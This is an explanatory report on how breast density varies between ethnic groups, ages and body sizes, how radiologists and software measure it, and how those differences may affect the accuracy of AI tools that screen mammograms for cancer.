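# Breast Density Differences Between Populations and the Reliability of AI in Mammography Screening

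## Mammograms, breast density and the software that reads them

Breast density is the share of the breast made up of fibrous and glandular tissue rather than fat. On a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), dense tissue appears white and fat appears dark. Density varies between women, and average density varies between populations. Tumours also appear white, so dense tissue can hide them. Screening programmes, which invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms, have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for cancer in the images. Developers build and tune this software on mammograms from particular groups of women, so it may find fewer cancers or raise more false alarms when a clinic uses it on women with a different mix of densities.

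### How a mammogram forms

A mammography machine presses the breast between two plates and sends low-energy X-rays through it to a detector. Tissue weakens the beam, an effect called attenuation, and the intensity falls exponentially with depth. *Decoding Breast Cancer in X-ray Mammograms* gives the relation as I(z) = I₀ × exp(−μz), where I₀ is the initial intensity, z is the depth of tissue crossed and μ is a coefficient that depends on the tissue. Fat has the lowest coefficient, so more of the beam reaches the detector and fat looks dark in the image. Glandular and fibrous tissue weaken the beam more and look white, according to *Mammographic density, lobular involution, and risk of breast cancer*.

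*Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* notes that a tumour weakens the beam about as much as dense tissue does. How clearly the tumour shows depends on its contrast with its surroundings. If a tumour of thickness d replaces normal tissue, the intensity behind it changes by a factor of exp(−(μ_tumour − μ_surroundings) × d). In fat, the two coefficients differ enough for the tumour to stand out as a white spot, but in dense tissue they are nearly equal, so the factor is close to 1 and the tumour barely shows. Radiologists still find many cancers in dense breasts because other signs can remain visible, such as specks of calcium, a spiky outline or distortion of the tissue around the tumour.

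A mammogram also flattens a three-dimensional breast into two dimensions, so dense tissue above or below a tumour adds white to the same spot. *More than density*, a Dutch study of software that predicts where tumours will be hard to see, attributes masking (the hiding of a tumour by dense tissue) to this overlap. Screening clinics therefore usually take two views of each breast, one from above and one at a slant from the side, for a total of four images per woman. Tissue that overlaps in one view may separate in the other.

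### How radiologists and software describe density

Radiologists grade density by eye on a four-step scale that belongs to BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The current wording is in the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

- A: the breasts are almost entirely fatty.
- B: there are scattered areas of dense tissue.
- C: the breasts are heterogeneously dense, and small masses may be hard to see.
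- D: the breasts are extremely dense, which makes mammography less sensitive.

Doctors call categories C and D "dense". The fourth edition of BI-RADS tied the four categories to percentages of dense tissue, and the fifth, in 2013, replaced the percentages with wording about how dense tissue can hide tumours, according to *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*. The 2025 edition keeps the four categories but puts more weight on the densest region of the breast, according to a commentary in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). A mostly fatty breast with one compact dense area can therefore be classed as C.

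Software can measure density as a number instead. Percent density is the dense area divided by the whole breast area, the formula used in *Associations between breast density and a panel of single nucleotide polymorphisms*. Absolute density is the amount of dense tissue, in cm² on the flat image or in cm³ if the software also estimates thickness. *Cigarette smoking and mammographic breast density in post-menopausal women* measured both percent and absolute density by volume.

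Percent and absolute density can rank the same women differently. Suppose two women each have 50 cm³ of dense tissue, one in a breast of 250 cm³ and the other in a breast of 1,000 cm³. Their absolute density is identical, but their percent density is 20% and 5%. Volpara, a commercial program with grades modeled on the BI-RADS categories, separates those grades at 3.5%, 7.5% and 15.5% of breast volume. It would put the woman with the smaller breast in D and the woman with the larger one in B.

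### Masking and cancer risk

Dense breast tissue hides tumours on mammograms and is associated with a higher chance of developing breast cancer. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography* (Payne, Hickman and colleagues, 2024) shows both in a British cohort of 49,948 women aged 50 to 70, whose breast density was graded with Volpara. Two human readers examined each mammogram, without AI. In the table and throughout this report, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags.

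| Category | Share of women | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.3% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 75.0% |
| B | 46.4% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 73.5% |
| C | 26.6% | 8.5 | 5.7 | 59.8% |
| D | 9.7% | 8.3 | 7.9 | 51.3% |

The total number of cancers rose by about a third between categories B and D, from 12.2 to 16.1 per 1,000, but screening found slightly fewer in D than in B. The additional cancers were all found between screens. Dense breasts also led to more false alarms. The readers recalled 24 women without cancer per 1,000 in category A, compared with 46 in C and 44 in D.

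Payne and colleagues calculated sensitivity in the usual way, dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers, because missed cancers cannot be counted on the day. This method counts every cancer that appears before the next round as missed, including any that started to grow after the mammogram. Britain screens every three years, and half of the interval cancers in this cohort were found more than two years after the screen. In the Netherlands, which screens every two years, *Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography* reports higher sensitivity at every density, from 85.7% in the lowest category to 61.0% in the highest. The shorter interval probably accounts for some of the higher sensitivity. Sensitivity falls by about 24 percentage points from the lowest density category to the highest in both countries. Besides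 masking, interval cancers in both countries occur because readers overlook or misjudge visible signs and because some tumours lie outside the image.

High density is the strongest common predictor of breast cancer after age, according to *International breast density and cancer risk assessment workshop*. Bodewes, van Asselt and colleagues (2022), in *Mammographic breast density and the risk of breast cancer*, pooled nine studies with 386,590 women. After adjustment for other risk factors, women in category D had 2.11 times the odds of breast cancer of women in B, and 3.89 times the odds of women in A. The unadjusted odds ratio for C against B was 1.28. Older reviews, based mostly on film mammograms and older scales, had found a four- to fivefold difference in risk between the densest and the fattiest breasts. All nine studies came from Western or otherwise developed countries, so they show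 how risk varies among women there but not how it compares between populations.

Cancer risk seems to depend on the amount of dense tissue as well as the density category. In *Combining quantitative and qualitative breast density measures to assess breast cancer risk*, three quarters of the women with extremely dense breasts also had a large dense volume, and their odds of cancer were more than two and a half times those of a reference group in category B. The other quarter had a small dense volume, and their odds were about 1.5 times those of the reference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

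### What the AI tools do

Commercial AI for mammography does three jobs. *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, a guide from the American advocacy group DenseBreast-info, lists them alongside the products. Density tools such as Volpara grade how dense the breast is. Detection tools look for signs of existing cancer. Risk tools estimate a woman's chance of getting breast cancer in the next few years, which can help doctors decide whom to offer extra tests. A healthy woman can correctly get a high result from a risk tool, but a high result from a detection tool would be a false alarm.

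Detection tools are the main concern here. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, programs with very many adjustable numbers that developers fit to large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. Designs differ, but a typical tool gives each suspicious region in each of the four images a number. It then combines the numbers into a single score for the whole examination, usually counting a spot visible in both views of a breast more than a spot visible in one. It flags the mammogram if the score is above a cut-off. Developers or clinics choose the cut-off using the scores of a particular set of women, the calibration population.

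What a flag leads to is up to the screening programme. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and AI can fit into that routine in several places:

- As a second reader, the software takes over one of the two readings or checks the mammograms that people have cleared.
- For triage, it scores the mammograms beforehand, and the score settles how many people read each one.
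- As decision support, it marks suspicious spots on the image for the radiologist to consider.

The largest trial so far, EDITH in the United Kingdom, tests two of these arrangements against ordinary double reading. It opened in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes one group in which AI looks for cancers after a human reader has finished, and another in which AI sorts mammograms first, so that one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read the rest.

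Sweden is further along. Its MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, used AI for both triage and decision support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and many Swedish regions have already started to adopt AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

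### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a detection tool reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, of whom 60 have breast cancer. Its sensitivity is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of women without cancer whom it flags, is 5%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 497 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,443 | 9,455 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 48 cancers and misses 12. It also raises 497 false alarms, so only about 9% of the women it flags have cancer. That share is low because cancer is rare, so 5% of the 9,940 healthy women is a much larger group than 80% of the 60 women with cancer. If the false positive rate were 1.5%, there would be 149 false alarms, and about 24% of flagged women would have cancer.

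The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 4.8. It is easy to calculate, but a low rate can mean either that a programme misses tumours or that few of the women screened have cancer. Interval cancers help to distinguish the two. If all 12 missed cancers came to light before the next screening round, the interval cancer rate would be 1.2 per 1,000.

The MASAI trial gives an idea of how accurate radiologists are when they work with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with ordinary double reading. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference is the 12% reduction in the AusDoc headline, and it could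 easily be due to chance. The trial did show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

Lowering the cut-off raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and raising it lowers both. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. The 60 women with cancer and 9,940 without make 596,400 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction in which the woman with cancer scores higher (ties count as half). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.93 for a commercial system on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. In the Norwegian study, a simulation on past images, triage could have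 cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

A model with a good AUC can still have a poor cut-off. If every score in a new group of women were higher by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but the old cut-off would flag many more women. One possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or tune a model and the data a clinic uses it on. A change in the density mix (the shares of women in categories A to D) is one form of distribution shift.

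## How breast density differs between populations

About two thirds of Asian women screened for breast cancer in the United States have dense breasts, compared with a little over a third of Black women. These figures come from *Impact of BMI on Prevalence of Dense Breasts by Race and Ethnicity* (Kerlikowske, Bissell and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 2,667,207 screening examinations of 866,033 women aged 40 to 74 between 2005 and 2021. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of seven regional registries that link mammography records to cancer diagnoses. Radiologists at 140 clinics had graded breast density on the BI-RADS scale during routine care. Women reported their own race and ethnicity, and the study excluded those who named more than one race.

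| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 12.4% |
| B | 29.9% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 50.7% |
| C | 49.9% | 37.6% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| D | 16.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Dense (C or D) | 66.0% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
| Obese | 8.5% | 30.6% | 39.3% | 58.4% |

Hispanic and White women have dense breasts almost equally often. The groups differ most in category D, which is more than four times as common among Asian women as among Black women. Obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, is more common among Black women than among Asian women. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

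### Adjusting for age and body weight

Breasts usually gain fat as women gain weight, which lowers the share of dense tissue. Kerlikowske and colleagues therefore estimated how common dense breasts would be in each group if all four had the same distribution of age, menopausal status and BMI. They divided each estimate by the prevalence in the whole population, weighting the groups by the 2020 US census. A ratio of 1.19 means dense breasts are 19% more common in that group than in the whole population.

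| | No adjustment | Adjusted for age and menopause | Also adjusted for BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| White | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

Adjusting for age and menopause changes the ratios only slightly for most groups, because they are of similar age. Hispanic women were younger, with four in ten in their forties compared with about three in ten of the other women, so their ratio drops after the adjustment. Also adjusting for BMI cuts the Asian ratio sharply and reverses the order of Black and White women.

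A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal happens. Suppose 60% of the women in group X are obese, compared with 30% in group Y. In group X, 30% of the obese women and 60% of the others have dense breasts. In group Y, the figures are 25% and 55%. Women in X are therefore more likely to have dense breasts than women in Y, whether or not they are obese. Yet only 42% of X have dense breasts overall, compared with 46% of Y, because more women in X are obese and dense breasts are less common among obese women. If only 30% of X were obese, 51% of the group would have dense breasts.

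Black women had dense breasts more often than White women only among those who were overweight or obese. Among women of normal weight, they had them less often. The adjusted ratio of 1.08 averages over these differences. Smaller studies also disagree about the adjusted difference. *Determinants of Mammographic Breast Density by Race Among a Large Screening Population* (Moore, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared 14,673 African American and 23,166 White women at a breast centre in St Louis. After adjustment, African American women had 1.31 times the odds of extremely dense rather than almost entirely fatty breasts, but 0.91 times the odds of heterogeneously dense ones. In Philadelphia, Anne Marie McCarthy and colleagues found no racial difference in BI-RADS density after adjustment, according to Healio's *Racial differences in breast density may affect cancer risk assessment, screening* (2016).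 The adjusted difference between Black and White women is small and uncertain, but in both the national consortium and St Louis, Black women had dense breasts less often before adjustment.

The unadjusted difference is the one that affects detection tools, because the software analyzes an image of each woman at her actual age and weight. Adjusted ratios help explain why groups differ, but they do not describe the mammograms a clinic will produce. A clinic that planned from them would expect dense mammograms to be more common among Black women than among White women. If its patients resembled those in the consortium, dense mammograms would instead be less common among Black women, at about 370 per 1,000 compared with 455 for White women.

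The density mix changes when software moves between groups. By the same crude figures, 10,000 women with the White density mix include 790 in category D and 1,130 in category A, while 10,000 with the Asian mix include 1,610 in D and 420 in A. Images may also differ between groups with equal shares of dense breasts. White and Hispanic women in the consortium had dense breasts equally often, but more of the Hispanic women were obese, so their breasts were probably larger and thicker on average.

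### Percent and absolute density rank groups differently

BI-RADS categories mostly reflect the percentage of the breast that is dense. Ranking groups or individual women by the amount of dense tissue can give a different order. For example, a small breast with 30 cm² of dense tissue in an image area of 100 cm² has a percent density of 30%. A large breast with 40 cm² in an image area of 200 cm² has a percent density of 20%, but it contains a third more dense tissue.

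Women with a higher BMI tend to have a lower percent density but a larger volume of dense tissue, according to *Lifetime changes in body fatness and breast density in postmenopausal women*, a study of more than 5,000 women.

The Philadelphia study found the same contrast between groups. McCarthy and colleagues looked at BI-RADS categories and also used automated software to measure density in 5,282 Black women (mean BMI 32.4) and 4,216 White women (mean BMI 26.4). Black women had lower percent density by area (12.3% versus 17.1%) and by volume (9.8% versus 11.6%). But they had more dense tissue, 266.9 cm³ versus 196.1 cm³, Healio reported. The dense area on the flat image was about the same in both groups, probably because the same white area can contain more dense tissue in a thicker breast.

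In *Interplay of BMI and volumetric breast density measures and breast cancer risk*, Mahmoud, Winham and colleagues (2025) found this pattern again using Volpara in 526 Black and 3,173 White women from Philadelphia and the Mayo Clinic. After adjustment for BMI, BI-RADS density was more strongly linked to cancer in Black women than in White women. Dense volume was linked to cancer about equally in both groups, with or without the adjustment. The same BI-RADS category can therefore correspond to different levels of risk in women of different weights, which matters more for tools that predict risk than for tools that detect cancer.

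### Forty groups in 22 countries

American studies compare groups who live in one country and often attend the same clinics. The International Consortium on Mammographic Density compares women across 22 countries, including Kenya, Iran, India, Japan, Mexico and Norway. It pools 27 existing studies and divides the women into 40 groups by ethnicity and location, so Chinese women in Singapore, for example, are in a different group from Chinese women in Malaysia. In *Mammographic density and ageing*, Burton, Maskarinec and colleagues (2017) analysed 11,423 of the women, aged 35 to 85 and free of breast cancer.

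Three experienced readers measured the dense area on all the images with the same computer program. The consortium assigned images to them in random batches and had some read twice. Central reading removes differences between local radiologists, but the mammography machines still varied. The consortium aimed for about 200 premenopausal and 200 postmenopausal women from each group, so its averages are useful for comparing groups but do not give the density mix of any country's screening programme.

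Ward, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *The association of age at menarche and adult height with mammographic density*, give figures for 10,681 women from the consortium. These are the results for the five largest ethnic groupings:

| | Median percent density | Median dense area | Mean BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24% | 24 cm² | 23.2 |
| White | 22% | 27 cm² | 26.7 |
| Black | 17% | 34 cm² | 30.3 |
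| Middle Eastern | 16% | 29 cm² | 29.6 |
| South Asian and Malay | 16% | 22 cm² | 26.3 |

East Asian women have the highest percent density but almost the smallest dense area. Black women have the largest dense area but a fairly low percent density. South Asian and Malay women are low on both measures.

Burton and colleagues found that, among women of the same BMI, East Asian women had the smallest breasts and Black women the largest. The average breast in the consortium covered 156 cm² of the image. At the same BMI, their estimates imply roughly 130 to 150 cm² for East Asian women and 170 to 190 cm² for Black women. The same dense area would therefore produce a higher percent density in East Asian women than in Black women of the same BMI.

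Density fell with age almost everywhere. Average percent density was 29.9% in women aged 35 to 39, 22.5% at 50 to 54 and 16.3% at 65 to 69. The amount of dense tissue fell over the same ages while breasts grew larger, and both changes lower the percentage.

To separate the effect of menopause from that of age, Burton and colleagues compared women of the same age, BMI and childbearing history. They worked with the square root of percent density, so the size of a drop in percentage points depends on the starting density. Menopause lowered the square root by 0.46, which would take a woman from a percent density of 25% to 20.6% (a square root of 5 to 4.54). Ten years of ageing lowered the square root by 0.24 before menopause and by 0.38 after it. The same woman would reach about 17% ten years after menopause, if differences between women of different ages reflect how one woman changes over time.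 The consortium could not check this directly because it examined each woman only once.

These effects were similar across the 40 groups. Only 16.5% of the variation in the estimated effect of menopause reflected real differences between groups, and the rest was consistent with chance. The speed of decline varied somewhat, with the square root of breast density falling after menopause by 0.17 per decade in Black women and 0.42 in White women.

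The age at which a programme starts screening therefore affects the share of screened women who have dense breasts, whatever their ethnicity. Starting age helps explain why more than 80% of women had dense breasts in a Korean cohort with a mean age of 43.5, described in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*.

### Malaysia and New Zealand

The American data put all Asian women in a single group. *Ethnic Differences in Mammographic Densities* (Mariapun, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared 205 Chinese, 138 Malay and 199 Indian women, who would all be in that group, at one Malaysian screening programme. The study measured density using automated software on images from a single model of machine. Average percent density was 31.7% in Chinese women, 23.5% in Malay women and 21.5% in Indian women. The dense areas were nearly identical, at 27.0, 26.9 and 25.9 cm². Almost the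 whole difference in percent density came from fat, which covered 63.6 cm² of the image in Chinese women, 95.0 cm² in Malay women and 104.5 cm² in Indian women.

The Chinese women were also thinner, with a mean BMI of 23.7, compared with about 27 in the other groups. After adjustment for BMI, age, menopause and childbearing, their percent density was 28.5%, compared with 24.2% for Malay women and 24.3% for Indian women. The participants had volunteered for subsidised screening and were better off and better educated than the average Malaysian, so the figures may not hold for the whole country.

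Ellison-Loschmann, McKenzie and colleagues (2013) measured breast density by volume instead of area in *Age and Ethnic Differences in Volumetric Breast Density in New Zealand Women*. They ran Volpara on the routine screening mammograms of 4,239 women, including Pakeha, who are New Zealanders mainly of British or other European descent.

| | Pakeha | Māori | Pacific | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
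| Women | 3,091 | 316 | 170 | 662 |
| Median breast volume | 924 cm³ | 984 cm³ | 1,107 cm³ | 604 cm³ |
| Median dense volume | 49.9 cm³ | 53.7 cm³ | 51.3 cm³ | 45.8 cm³ |
| Median percent density | 5.6% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Volpara grade equivalent to C or D | 36.2% | 33.5% | 24.7% | 54.1% |

Asian women had the least dense tissue but the highest percent density, because their breasts were by far the smallest. Māori women had nearly the same percent density as Pakeha women but more dense tissue. They still had 6% more after adjustment for age, X-ray machine and the volume of fat in the breast, which was used in place of BMI because the programme did not record weight. This difference is small, comes from a small group, and has a confidence interval of 1% to 12%. The dense volumes are several times smaller than those in Philadelphia, but software programs measure volume differently, so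 only comparisons within each study are reliable.

In the New Zealand data, breast density varied substantially with age as well as ethnicity. Among women aged 50 or younger, 51.5% of Pakeha women and 70.6% of Asian women had a density grade equivalent to C or D. Among older women, the shares were 29.1% and 43.7%. Younger Pakeha women were therefore more likely to have dense breasts than older Asian women.

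### How much each factor accounts for

BMI explains more of the variation in breast density between individual women than any other factor researchers have measured. In St Louis, Moore and colleagues found that BMI alone explained 26.2% of the variation in BI-RADS density. All the factors they considered, which also included age, menopause, race, childbearing, family history, alcohol and contraceptive use, together explained 33%. The odds of having extremely dense rather than almost entirely fatty breasts were 87% lower for each five-point increase in BMI. They were 86% lower in women aged 70 or older than in women in their forties, and 62% lower in women past menopause than in women before it. Among postmenopausal women, the odds were 34% higher in those who had ever used hormone therapy than in those who had not.

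In Mariapun and colleagues' study, age, BMI, menopause, childbearing and ethnicity accounted for 45.4% of the variation in percent density. A similar set of factors, without ethnicity, accounted for only 16.1% of the variation in dense area. BMI largely determines how much fat surrounds the dense tissue, so it affects percent density more strongly than dense area.

Twin studies attribute 60 to 75% of the variation in density to inherited factors, according to *Genome-wide association study of Asian women identifies putative mammographic density-associated loci*. This share overlaps with those above because body weight and age at menopause are also partly inherited. It describes differences between women within a population. A trait can be highly heritable within two populations even when the difference between their averages comes from diet, childbearing or other environmental factors.

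Factors that affect density in individual women do not always explain differences between groups. Age strongly affects a woman's density but explains little of the difference between American racial groups, because their ages are similar. It can explain much more of the difference between screening programmes that start at 40 and those that start at 50. BMI helps explain differences between both individuals and groups. In the American consortium, adjusting for BMI cut the excess of dense breasts among Asian women from 48% to 19%. In Malaysia, adjusting for age and BMI removed about 40% of the gap in percent density between Chinese and Malay women and half of the gap between Chinese and Indian women.

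Breast size is harder to separate out, because percent density is calculated partly from it. Ellison-Loschmann and colleagues adjusted dense volume for the amount of fat in the breast, but they did not adjust percent density because it is so closely related to the amount of fat.

Hormone therapy can keep density high after menopause. In the 22-country consortium, the drop in density at menopause was about a quarter as large in current users as in women who had never used it, and the data were also consistent with no drop in current users. Among women in the consortium whose history was known, 36% of White women had used hormone therapy at some point, compared with 14% of Black women and 8% of South Asian and Malay women. Hormone use could therefore add to the difference in density between these groups, but BMI probably contributes more, since many women in every group have never taken hormones.

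### Variation within groups

Race and ethnicity in these studies are social categories that women usually choose from a list, and the lists differ between countries. *Correlation of ethnicity with breast density as assessed by Quantra™* (Tzias, George and colleagues, 2011), a London study of 428 patients with breast symptoms, used "Asian" for women from the Indian subcontinent. These women had the lowest average density of the three groups, at 21.9%, compared with 24.3% for Black women and 24.7% for White women, which is the opposite of the American result for "Asian" women. The 22-country consortium also found large differences among women who could be grouped as "Asian". Median percent density was 24% in East Asian women and 16% in South Asian and Malay women, a wider gap than that between White women (22%) and Black women (17%).

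Density also varies widely within each group. Given the density mixes above, an Asian woman picked at random from the American consortium would be in a denser category than a randomly picked Black woman about half the time, in the same category about a third of the time, and in a less dense category about one time in six. In the 22-country consortium, the middle half of Black women had percent densities between 10% and 26%, and the middle half of East Asian women between 16% and 35%.

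The share of women with dense breasts within the same racial or ethnic group also varies between clinics. In *Factors Associated with Longitudinal Changes in Mammographic Density*, Park, Ziogas and colleagues (2023) studied 3,392 postmenopausal women at a California health system. Dense breasts were less common among Hispanic women (36.7%) than among White women (49.4%), although the rates were about the same in the national consortium. The younger age of the consortium's Hispanic women probably explains part of the discrepancy.

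In St Louis, 37.3% of White women and 24.5% of African American women had dense breasts, compared with 45.5% and 37.0% in the national consortium. The difference between the two sources for African American women is larger than the national gap between Black and White women. The St Louis centre screened women over 74, whom the consortium study excluded, and its radiologists may have graded density differently.

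## How density is measured, and why the measurements disagree

Either a radiologist or a computer program assesses breast density. Different radiologists and programs put different shares of the same women in category D. Two populations with the same breast density can therefore appear to differ when they are measured differently, and a real difference can be missed.

### Grades by eye

The BI-RADS categories changed meaning in 2013, when the fifth edition dropped the cutoffs of 25%, 50% and 75% dense tissue. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, attribute the change partly to disagreement between visual estimates and volume software. A breast that was 40% dense belonged in category B under the older rules, but under the newer ones it can belong in C if the dense tissue sits together in one area where it could hide a small mass. The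 American consortium's data, from 2005 to 2021, span this change. That matters little for comparing groups that the same clinics graded in the same years, but it would distort a comparison between a dataset from 2010 and one from 2020.

Radiologists also disagree when they look at the same images. In *Inter-observer agreement in visual analogue scale assessment of percentage breast density*, 12 experienced readers each estimated percent density for the same 120 women. In the worst case, two estimates for one woman differed by almost 68 percentage points. Average differences between pairs of readers ranged from less than 1 point to nearly 29, so some readers consistently saw denser breasts than others.

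Studies of the four categories usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two readers each call half of the women dense and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Many studies use a weighted version that gives partial credit when readers are only one category apart.

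Radiologists' disagreement about density can be nearly as large as the differences between populations. Between 2011 and 2013, 83 radiologists at 30 American clinics graded 216,783 screening mammograms. One radiologist rated 6.3% of mammograms as dense and another rated 84.5% as dense. The middle half of radiologists ranged from 28.9% to 50.9%, a spread of 22 points, and adjusting for their patients' age, race and BMI barely narrowed it. By comparison, the gap between Asian and Black women in the American consortium is 29 points. An average over hundreds of radiologists is fairly safe from this problem, provided the groups share the same readers, but an average from a clinic with three radiologists is not.

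Density grades are also inconsistent over time. *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* followed 61,177 American women through at least three screens in about five years. Radiologists gave 56.8% of the women the same category every time, and a commercial AI model did so for 81.0%. Density changes slowly at most ages, so a grade that rises and then falls is probably an error. Radiologists produced that pattern in 15.3% of the women and the AI model in 4.9%. Even when one radiologist read all of a woman's mammograms, the category stayed the same in only 67.0% of cases. The AI model's greater consistency doesn't show that its grades are more accurate, because a program that made the same mistake every year would also be consistent.

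### Software that measures area or volume

Area software measures density as the share of the breast's pixels that are bright. Busana, Eng and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of type of full-field digital image on mammographic density assessment*, compared two such programs: Cumulus, in which an operator sets the brightness above which a pixel counts as dense, and LIBRA, which needs no operator. Neither program measures how thick the dense tissue is.

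Volumetric software estimates that thickness from the physics of the X-ray beam. At each point of the image, the program compares the intensity I with I_fat, the intensity it would expect behind the same thickness of pure fat. Because tissue weakens the beam exponentially, the thickness of dense tissue in simplified form is

h = ln(I_fat / I) / (μ_dense − μ_fat).

Suppose the attenuation coefficients of dense tissue and fat differ by 0.3 per cm, and a pixel of the detector receives 74% of the radiation it would receive if the breast were all fat. The dense tissue above that pixel is then ln(1/0.74) / 0.3, or about 1 cm, thick. The dense volume is the sum of each pixel's dense thickness multiplied by its area. The calculation also needs the compressed thickness of the breast, the exposure and the properties of the detector, which the machine stores with the image.

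Two programs that both measure breast density by volume can give different results. *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software* tested Volpara and Quantra on the mammograms of 992 women whose breast density radiologists had also graded.

| Radiologists' category | Women | Median percent density, Volpara | Median percent density, Quantra |
|---|---|---|---|
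| A | 177 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| B | 410 | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| C | 294 | 10.2% | 16.1% |
| D | 111 | 19.3% | 23.1% |

Both programs rank the categories in the same order, but Quantra's typical figure for category B is close to Volpara's for category C. The more serious disagreement is over the amount of dense tissue, which rose with the category in Volpara's measurements but showed no clear trend in Quantra's. The categories also overlap so widely that radiologists put women with a Volpara density of about 8% in all four.

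Software that reports density categories must also set percentage cutoffs between them. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* used LIBRA to sort one large set of normal mammograms, with category D starting at 75% dense tissue by area, and Volpara to sort a British set, with D starting at 15.5% by volume. Category D held 0.4% of the first set and 9.6% of the second. Most of that gap probably comes from the different cutoffs rather than from differences between the women.

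*Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of studies comparing software with radiologists. In 13 studies of Volpara, kappa ranged from −0.40, worse than chance, to 0.83. On average, the software called 3 percentage points more mammograms dense than radiologists did, a difference that could be due to chance. But results differed widely between studies, and nearly all of that variation (98%) was beyond what chance would produce. Differences in Volpara version, BI-RADS edition or make of machine did not consistently explain it.

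### The scanner's effect

A mammography machine produces two versions of each image. In the unprocessed version, pixel values are proportional to the X-rays that reached the detector. The manufacturer's software then sharpens the image and adjusts its contrast for the radiologist, and clinics often keep only this processed version. Processing makes the volumetric calculation inaccurate. If processing raised the 74% in the example above to 80%, the formula would give 0.74 cm of dense tissue instead of 1 cm.

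British screening clinics do not routinely store unprocessed images. In *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density*, Ellis, Gomes and colleagues (2026) therefore trained neural networks to estimate Volpara's measurements from processed images. They built a separate network for each of the three main makers of mammography machines in Britain. The correlation with Volpara's dense volume was 0.976 for Hologic, 0.968 for Siemens and 0.954 for GE, and was higher for makers with more women in the training data. The networks tended to underestimate large dense volumes. In one large, dense breast, Volpara measured 433 cm³ and the network predicted 209 cm³, because the processing had boosted local contrast and made dense areas look less dense. This error would make the difference between a population with many large, dense breasts and one with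 few look smaller than it is.

Density readings can differ between machines even on unprocessed images. In *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images*, Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025) ran Volpara on such images from three Belgian screening centres within 50 km of each other, each with a different make of machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Hologic |
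|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,083 | 531 | 244 |
| A | 9.9% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| B | 43.1% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| C | 33.6% | 29.6% | 24.6% |
| D | 13.4% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Median percent density | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Cut-off for the densest tenth | 16.1% | 13.6% | 13.8% |

Breasts were dense (C or D) in 47% of the Siemens group, 39% of the GE group and 34% of the Hologic group. The Hologic group was older, which accounts for some of its lower density, but the Siemens and GE groups had almost the same average age. Wagner and colleagues assumed that the women at the three centres were otherwise alike but gave no figures for BMI, so breast density may really have differed between the towns. They could not identify what caused the difference between machines, since Siemens and Hologic use similar detectors and X-ray beams. In Norwegian data, the share of women in the top category also differed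 between Siemens and Hologic machines.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar images

Neural networks can also learn to grade density from labelled mammograms, without a physical model. The label is usually the category a radiologist chose. The networks work on processed images, so they also learn how images from the machines in the training set look.

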